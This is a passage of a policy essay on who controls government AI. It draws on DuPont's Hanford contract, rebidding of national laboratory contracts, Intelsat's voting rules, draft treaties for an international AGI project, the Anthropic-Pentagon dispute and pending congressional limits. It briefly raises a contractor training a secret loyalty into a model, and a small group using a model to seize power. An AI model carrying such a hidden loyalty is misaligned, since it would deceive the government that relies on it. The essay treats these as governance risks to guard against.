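An expiry clause has to specify who keeps the model weights. The clause does little if the project's budget ends but the defence ministry still has the model. The weights could pass to the licensed developers, or stay in storage that nobody can open without the consent of several institutions.

### DuPont's one-dollar contract

The Manhattan Project is the best-known precedent for a plant that the government owns and a contractor runs. In autumn 1942 General Leslie Groves, who led the project, asked the chemical company DuPont to build and operate the plutonium works. The Department of Energy's *DuPont Company* describes DuPont as reluctant because it was short of technical staff and its engineers thought regular production by 1945 was unlikely. Critics had called the company a "merchant of death" after the First World War, and its leaders feared new accusations of profiteering.

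DuPont accepted in December on unusual terms. The government would pay all the company's costs plus a fixed fee of one dollar, protect it against losses, and own any patents. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account published in 1945, says that accountants audited the allowances for overheads and that DuPont had to return whatever it did not spend. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported in 1950 that the government had only just paid the dollar because closing the contract had taken so long.

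These terms removed two common sources of a supplier's influence. DuPont could not profit from a larger programme or control who used the inventions afterwards. An AI contractor with no rights in the weights would be in a similar position.

But DuPont insisted on complete control of the work, and it used that control to switch the reactors to water cooling after first accepting a helium-cooled design. Owning the plant protects the government from a contractor that withholds the product, but not from one that tampers with it, for example by training a secret loyalty into a model.

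DuPont left Hanford in 1946 despite a strong plea from the secretary of war, but the government kept the plant and General Electric took over running it. In 1950 officials asked DuPont to build the next reactors, at Savannah River in South Carolina. DuPont again accepted a one-dollar fee, but demanded full responsibility for the project and a letter from President Truman confirming that national security required it. Even a company that earns nothing can bargain if the government thinks nobody else can do the job. The letter is worth copying because it made the president take personal responsibility for the request.

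### Putting the laboratories out to bid

Congress kept this model for the national laboratories after the war. The definition of a "management and operating contract" in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (*17.601 Definition*) covers research establishments that the government either owns or controls, so an AI laboratory in leased data centres could qualify.

A government that owns a laboratory can replace its operator by putting the contract out to bid, but the US Energy Department seldom did so for decades. In 2003 GAO's *Contract Reform* found that the department had opened only 6 of its 16 research laboratory contracts to competition. Some of the other ten dated from the 1940s. Congress then barred the department from spending its 2004 budget on management contracts it had not opened to competition, according to Government Executive's *Energy to open more nuclear lab contracts to competition*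 (2004).

The University of California had run Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, since 1943. The Los Angeles Times article *Power and Money in Los Alamos Contract* reported that after financial and security failures there, the Energy Department invited rival bids and raised the annual fee ninefold, to as much as $79 million. The university still won in December 2005, with the engineering company Bechtel as its partner. The new team lost the contract after a badly packed barrel of waste from the laboratory burst in 2014 and shut a disposal site for about three years, but Exchange Monitor reports that the university stayed on under the next contract.

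Competition brought in new partners and a much higher fee, but it did not remove the university. Competitions also remain infrequent. The Department of Energy's *Management and Operating (M&O) Contracts* shows that Argonne National Laboratory's operator won a five-year contract by competition in 2006. The operator then earned 15 more years through good performance and received a five-year extension, without competition, to 2031. On that schedule, the operator of an AI laboratory that opened in 2026 would not have to compete for the contract again until 2051. Two or three years would be a better interval for AI, provided a second company already had staff who could run the models.

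Rebidding the contract restrains the contractor, but it can also help a head of government replace it with a more compliant one. The contract should therefore let an outside board block a dismissal that looks like retaliation.

### Votes in Intelsat

A joint project between countries can restrain a head of government in a way a national contract cannot, because the other members don't work for that person. Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, was founded in 1964 to own and run a global satellite network. The United States held most of the votes at first. COMSAT, a private company that Congress had created in 1962, represented the United States and also managed the system.

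The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gave each member votes equal to its quota, the percentage of the costs it had agreed to pay. Negotiators based the quotas on expected use, which they estimated from telephone traffic. The United States had 61.0 votes out of 100, the United Kingdom 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each.

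A simple majority of the votes cast decided ordinary matters, so the American representative could win those votes alone. But a meeting was valid only if the members present together held at least 8.5 more votes than the largest member. Fourteen listed matters, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, needed at least 12.5 more votes than the largest member held. For some decisions about the first satellites, that margin fell to 8.5 if the committee had not agreed within 60 days.

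COMSAT would have needed 73.5 votes to award a $5 million contract for one of those first satellites, or 69.5 after 60 days.

| Members in favour | Votes | Passes at once? | Passes after 60 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | No | No |
| United States and United Kingdom | 69.4 | No | No |
| United States, Canada, Australia and Japan | 69.5 | No | Yes |
| United States, France and West Germany | 73.2 | No | Yes |
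| United States, United Kingdom and France | 75.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone except the United States | 39.0 | No | No |

The American representative could block the contract alone but needed other members' votes to approve it. A united Europe could delay it for 60 days, after which Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly enough votes to pass it with the United States. New members' combined quotas could not exceed 17%, so the United States would keep at least 50.6% of the votes.

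The 1964 agreement was supposed to be temporary. It set a target of January 1970 for a permanent replacement but remained in force until the replacement took effect in February 1973. The member that benefited most from the interim terms therefore kept them for three extra years. An AI agreement could avoid this by making the largest member's voting share fall automatically on a fixed date.

The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) contains the permanent rules, which date from 1971. Each member's investment was now based on its actual use of the satellites, and its votes were based largely on its investment. No governor (a member's representative on the board) could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the other governors shared any excess equally. If the United States had been entitled to 50% of the votes on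 a board of 21, it would have kept 40% and each of the other 20 governors would have gained half a percentage point.

An important decision passed if it had the support of either at least four governors who together held two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, whatever their share of the votes. On a board of 21, the American governor held 40% of the votes and needed at least three allies with another 26.7% to pass a proposal by the first route. The American governor could block that route alone, but 18 other governors could still approve the proposal. To be sure of blocking it, the United States needed three other governors on its side.

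The second route limited American power more than the cap did, because a 40% share would otherwise have been enough for a veto. COMSAT also lost its management role at the end of the decade. These rules restrained the largest member and its company, but they gave legislatures little power, because each government, or the company it chose, cast the votes.

### MacAskill and Hadshar's case for an Intelsat for AI

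In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue that Intelsat shows governments can jointly build a technology with great commercial and strategic value. The United States could have built a network alone, but it gained legitimacy and influence by sharing control. Its allies gained access to the technology and a say in decisions. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

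Intelsat also moved quickly. Its founders reached agreement two years after Congress created COMSAT, and the network covered the world by 1969. MacAskill and Hadshar attribute this speed to the small number of negotiating parties and the decision to leave the hardest questions for the permanent agreement. They consider Intelsat a promising model for a multilateral AI project if there is one, but do not claim that such a project would be desirable.

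Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a draft treaty for such a project. The United States would have 52% of the votes. The other founders would be Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries important to chipmaking. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or which company develops it, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. Members would ban frontier training outside the project.

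The US government could still make many decisions alone under this draft. The list of major decisions includes deploying a model, but not who may use it before deployment. A simple majority would decide that, so the United States could reserve the strongest undeployed model for its own officials. The list should also include access before deployment.

A more basic problem is that a country with a copy of the model's weights could leave the project and keep using them. By contrast, a country that left Intelsat could not take the satellites with it, and even the United States needed ground stations abroad. The draft treaty would divide the encrypted weights among the founders, require two-thirds of them to agree before anyone could decrypt the model, and give every founder's leadership a switch to shut down the data centres. Splitting the weights this way may not be technically feasible. The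 chips also need the weights in usable form while the model runs, and half the computing power would be on American soil. If American officials copied the weights from a running system, they could run the model elsewhere even after the other founders shut down the data centres.

Treaties also change slowly. Intelsat's members took four years to negotiate the permanent agreement and bring it into force. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and less than four years later the US military was relying on a model to propose targets. The draft would allow interim terms to last until five years after AGI is developed or until 2045, whichever came first. Five years could be far too long if the first AGI helped to build much stronger systems within months. Reviewing the terms after each large gain in capability would suit AI better than waiting a fixed number of years. The project would then be unable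 to deploy the new model until the members had voted again.

MacAskill and Hadshar also acknowledge that AGI would have more important military uses than communications satellites, which would make members less willing to share it. Governments had also developed much of the early satellite technology, whereas private companies lead in AI. But American developers depend on chips from Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands, so allies may have more bargaining power than they had in 1964. That power would be greatest before the project had the chips it needed, so allies should secure their voting rights before supplying chips or machines.

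*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes leaving development to private companies with shareholders in many countries, which it argues would be more practical than a new international body if AGI is close. Relying on private companies would avoid putting all development in one state project. But foreign shareholders could do little to stop a host government from seizing the data centres, and a chief executive with special voting shares could outvote them all.

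## Who should set the limits: company, executive or legislature

Countries in a joint project would at least vote on its rules, but in an ordinary AI contract, a company and an executive agency settle the rules between themselves. People disagree about whether either should have that power.

People in this debate often confuse whether a limit is right with who may legitimately set it and who can enforce it. Someone could think that a ban on mass surveillance is right, but that a company has no right to impose it and only a court could enforce it.

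Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted by Newswav, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If he is taken at his word, the Pentagon agreed with Anthropic about which uses were wrong but objected to a supplier having the final say. Castro (2026), in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, likewise describes the disagreement as more about who controls the constraints than about what the Pentagon currently intends.

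### The case against a supplier's veto

The Pentagon's argument rests on accountability. Voters choose the president, the Senate confirms the defense secretary, and Congress and the courts can correct both, but the public can't vote Dario Amodei out of Anthropic. Rozenshtein makes the analogy that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then tell it which missions to fly.

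The analogy to aerospace contractors supports only part of the Pentagon's case. Castro notes that these contractors routinely impose safety standards and operational limits. Lockheed can set a safe speed limit for a jet, but it can't decide which country the Air Force bombs. A limit on autonomous weapons resembles the speed limit if the developer imposes it because the model is unreliable. A limit on surveillance is closer to choosing the mission, so it needs a different justification.

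A company's refusal to sell is a veto only if the government can't buy elsewhere. Anthropic's refusal came close to a veto in early 2026, but it would have blocked very little once the Pentagon had other models on its classified networks. The complaint that companies hold a veto is therefore strongest against a monopolist, and a second supplier would address it without forcing any company to accept every use of its models.

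Accountability is weakest when the government uses AI in secret. Voters who have never heard of a surveillance programme can't punish officials for it, and most members of Congress may not know about it either.

The Intercept reported Heidy Khlaaf's objection to companies deciding matters of state obligation. The objection seems stronger against supplying a targeting model than against restricting one. The law of armed conflict requires a state to distinguish civilians from combatants, and the state can't pass that duty to a supplier. A company whose model recommends targets takes over part of that judgement, whereas refusing to support an autonomous weapon doesn't change the state's duty. A guardrail could still make the duty harder to meet, for example if it stopped a model from estimating civilian casualties and left a commander with less information.

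### What a developer can fairly claim

Rozenshtein thinks Anthropic is free to keep its limits and the Pentagon is free to find another vendor, but neither may compel the other. This position justifies a company's refusal to sell to the armed forces, but it gives the company no say over how the government uses a rival's model.

Developers also know where their models fail. A developer might know that in poor light its model mistakes one civilian lorry in fifty for a military one, and the Pentagon needs that information. But engineering expertise can't settle how many such mistakes are acceptable in a war. A contract could require the developer to disclose the error rate and leave public officials to set the maximum acceptable rate.

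The developers' best argument is that the law has not caught up with AI. Rozenshtein points out that surveillance law dates from long before AI could monitor millions of people at once. If an analyst needs an hour to piece together someone's politics and friendships from public records, a million profiles would take 500 analysts a year. Legislators therefore had little reason to forbid such profiling. A model could do the same work in days. The government's practical power has grown greatly without a vote, and an "any lawful use" clause lets the government use all of it.

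It is therefore reasonable for a company to hold back until a legislature has considered the matter. But the company may still be wrong. Rozenshtein suggests that intelligence agencies might need AI analysis of public information to find real threats, and that autonomous weapons might sometimes reduce casualties. A company's limits can also change with its chief executive or its finances. Castro warns that government pressure could lead some developers to leave the federal market and others to weaken their safeguards.

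### Why a statute reaches further

Tillipman argues that contracts lack the public deliberation and durability of statutes, and that they bind only the parties who sign them. A law barring the Pentagon from a particular use of AI would apply no matter which company's model it ran, and would also cover open-weight models. Rozenshtein adds that Congress could regulate the seller as well, by specifying what companies must or must not build into government systems.

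A statute can also give the people it protects a right to sue, and Congress can forbid spending on a programme. Officials who knowingly spend money that Congress has not made available commit a crime, although they are almost never prosecuted.

But a statute can be as weak as a contract if nobody enforces it, as happened with the legal limits on how buyers use American weapons.

### What Congress has already passed

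Congress has mostly dealt with military AI through the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy law it passes every year. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 act. Many speed up adoption, and others require the Pentagon to write standards or send reports.

The Pentagon must now tell the defence committees within 30 days when it waives Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. An earlier act requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive. The Pentagon can therefore loosen its own rules as long as it tells Congress afterwards. On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive.

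The 2026 act also requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the most powerful systems might have few users. This is a serious gap in the safeguards against concentrated power, since a small group planning to seize control might use a model with only a few dozen users.

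### The limits in the 2027 defence bill

After the Anthropic dispute, several members of Congress proposed direct limits. *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill To Regulate The Pentagon's Use* (2026), from the senator's office, describes one of the strictest bills. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a Senate bill from Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, combines limits with a policy of using AI as much as practicable. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) covers a House bill from two Democrats and a Republican.

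| Proposal | Main limits | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Gillibrand | No AI for nuclear targeting or launch, mass domestic surveillance, or developing offensive fully autonomous weapons | Introduced on 2 June |
| Coons and Reed | Human judgement over lethal force, no AI launch decisions, a qualified ban on domestic surveillance | The Senate Armed Services Committee adopted much of it in June |
| Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs | Human oversight of lethal force, and a non-AI check on AI-generated targets for five years | Introduced on 17 July |
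| House defence bill | The Pentagon updates its own policy within a year, with procedures to identify responsible commanders | The House passed it on 22 July |

The Senate committee's bill goes much further than the House's. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the Senate bill would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. The Coons-Reed text, which the committee largely followed, requires a warrant for such monitoring and protects anyone reasonably believed to be in the country, including the foreign students whom OpenAI's March additions might leave out.

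But the Coons-Reed ban exempts "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". If an agency may legally buy location records from a broker, it could argue that the exemption lets it analyse them with AI. On that reading, the ban adds little to existing law, the same problem that weakens OpenAI's contract. The sponsors could fix this by listing the statutes that qualify. Liang (2026) writes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the committee's surveillance protections are less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills.

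On weapons, the committee keeps the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which Liang says has lacked a clear definition. The committee makes the phrase somewhat more specific by requiring that operators can intervene and that systems record how they chose targets. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that the systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

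The Coons-Reed text also exempts a weapon without continuous human monitoring if the secretary of defense judges it safer than the supervised alternatives and no defense committee objects within 30 days. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress must pass a law to block executive action and that a vote by one chamber is not enough, so a president could probably ignore a committee's objection.

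The Senate bill also covers purchasing. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) lists sections on competition in AI procurement, alternative models for the Pentagon's generative AI platform, and reporting on other transaction agreements. These provisions could reduce vendor lock-in and secrecy even if the limits on use fail.

None of these limits was law in early December 2026. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its version of the defense bill by 219 votes to 206, but an attempt to begin debate in the Senate failed in July. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders then negotiated a combined package, whose text was due within days. It adds that the administration typically lobbies for final changes at this stage, so the executive has a late chance to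 weaken limits on itself.

Bills that Congress doesn't pass lapse when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a veto with every member voting would still take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. The annual defence act remains the best bill to attach limits to, because vetoing it hurts a president politically. Trump vetoed it in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within ten days.

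### What limits cost

The Coons-Reed bill would require one review before the Pentagon starts developing a system and another before it fields it. If developers released a new model every four months and each review took three, the armed forces would have the newest model for only one month in four. The bill reduces this problem by treating a substantially similar variant as already reviewed. But a small update can change what a model refuses to do, so "similar" should depend on test results rather than the model's name.

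Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules could expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to revisit them. Expiry makes sense for testing standards, but a ban on tracking political opponents should not expire, because a president's allies could end it by blocking renewal.

The House bill on targets has a more obvious drawback, which is the staff time it would require. If a model proposed 300 targets a day and an analyst needed an hour to check each one against other sources, a command would need about 38 analysts working eight-hour shifts. But those analysts could also notice an illegal order and refuse it, so some of that staff time would preserve a human check that AI might otherwise remove.

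Contracts with different limits also cause practical problems. An officer who uses three companies' models may have to follow three sets of rules, and a planner can't be sure a task will still be allowed after a change of supplier. The Pentagon's wish for uniform terms is reasonable, and a statute could provide them while keeping some limits that go beyond existing law.

Rivalry with China is a strong argument against some limits but not others. A rule that delays a missile interceptor by seconds could lead to the loss of a ship, which is why the House bill exempts missile defence. But a ban on profiling American protesters would hardly weaken the armed forces against a foreign army.

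### The European model clauses

The European Union already combines legislation with contract terms for civilian AI. Its AI Act bans certain uses, such as some forms of social scoring, and sets requirements for high-risk systems. A network of public buyers supported by the European Commission has published model clauses that turn those requirements into contract terms. The 2025 edition has a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others.

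The full version requires the supplier to manage risks, document the system, keep logs, enable human oversight and submit to audits. The contract also describes the system's intended purpose. A city that buys a model to sort benefit claims can therefore demand evidence from the supplier instead of waiting for a regulator. But the clauses are voluntary, and a small city may struggle to get a large developer to sign them.

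Like GSA's clause for American agencies, the European clauses mostly bind the supplier. The main limits on the government come from legislation, so a public body can't escape the ban on social scoring by switching suppliers, and companies don't have to come up with the ban themselves. However, the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not have settled Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

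### A statutory floor and an executive that interprets it

In a combined approach, a statute sets the minimum and contracts add detail. Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defence technology company, supports this in the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026). She argues that legislation sets durable, uniform standards, while procurement can cover operational details that general rules can't. For example, a contract could require a new legal review whenever an update substantially changes a weapon. She adds that procurement can serve as a stopgap until general rules exist.

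A statute might bar an agency from using AI to track anyone in the country without court approval. The contract would specify which requests the system pauses, how an official enters the court order, and who can correct a mistaken block within an hour. The developer would check only that a court had authorised the surveillance, not judge whether it was wise. This would meet most of the Pentagon's objection to a corporate veto.

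The combination is much weaker if the executive both buys the model and decides what the law means. Government lawyers could conclude that the statute doesn't apply, and contracting officers could then write that conclusion into the contract. If a developer disagreed, the Pentagon could try to exclude it as a supply-chain risk.

Something similar happened with wiretapping. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally required a court order to wiretap people in the United States for foreign intelligence, and made violations a crime. In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to bypass the court, and the Justice Department defended the decision in secret opinions. Phone companies helped the NSA. The public learned of the programme in December 2005, and in 2008 Congress shielded the companies from lawsuits over it.

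A clear statute with criminal penalties had failed for years to stop the National Security Agency's warrantless surveillance programme. In March 2004, senior Justice Department officials refused to certify the programme as legal and prepared to resign, and President Bush changed part of it. One phone company, Qwest, reportedly refused to hand over call records without a court's approval, but the agency could still get records from its competitors.

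A statutory floor for AI should therefore not depend on how the executive interprets it. The statute should say that a Justice Department opinion can't replace the court order, and require the executive to send cleared members of Congress any opinion that narrows the limit. It should also forbid officials from excluding a supplier for insisting on the order. Every developer could then ask for the same document without risking its business, and an agency could not get around one company's refusal by going to another.

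A president could still defy both the statute and the courts. But an order to ignore a court is much harder to pass off as a routine legal judgement than a secret opinion is, and it gives officials and engineers a clearer reason to refuse.
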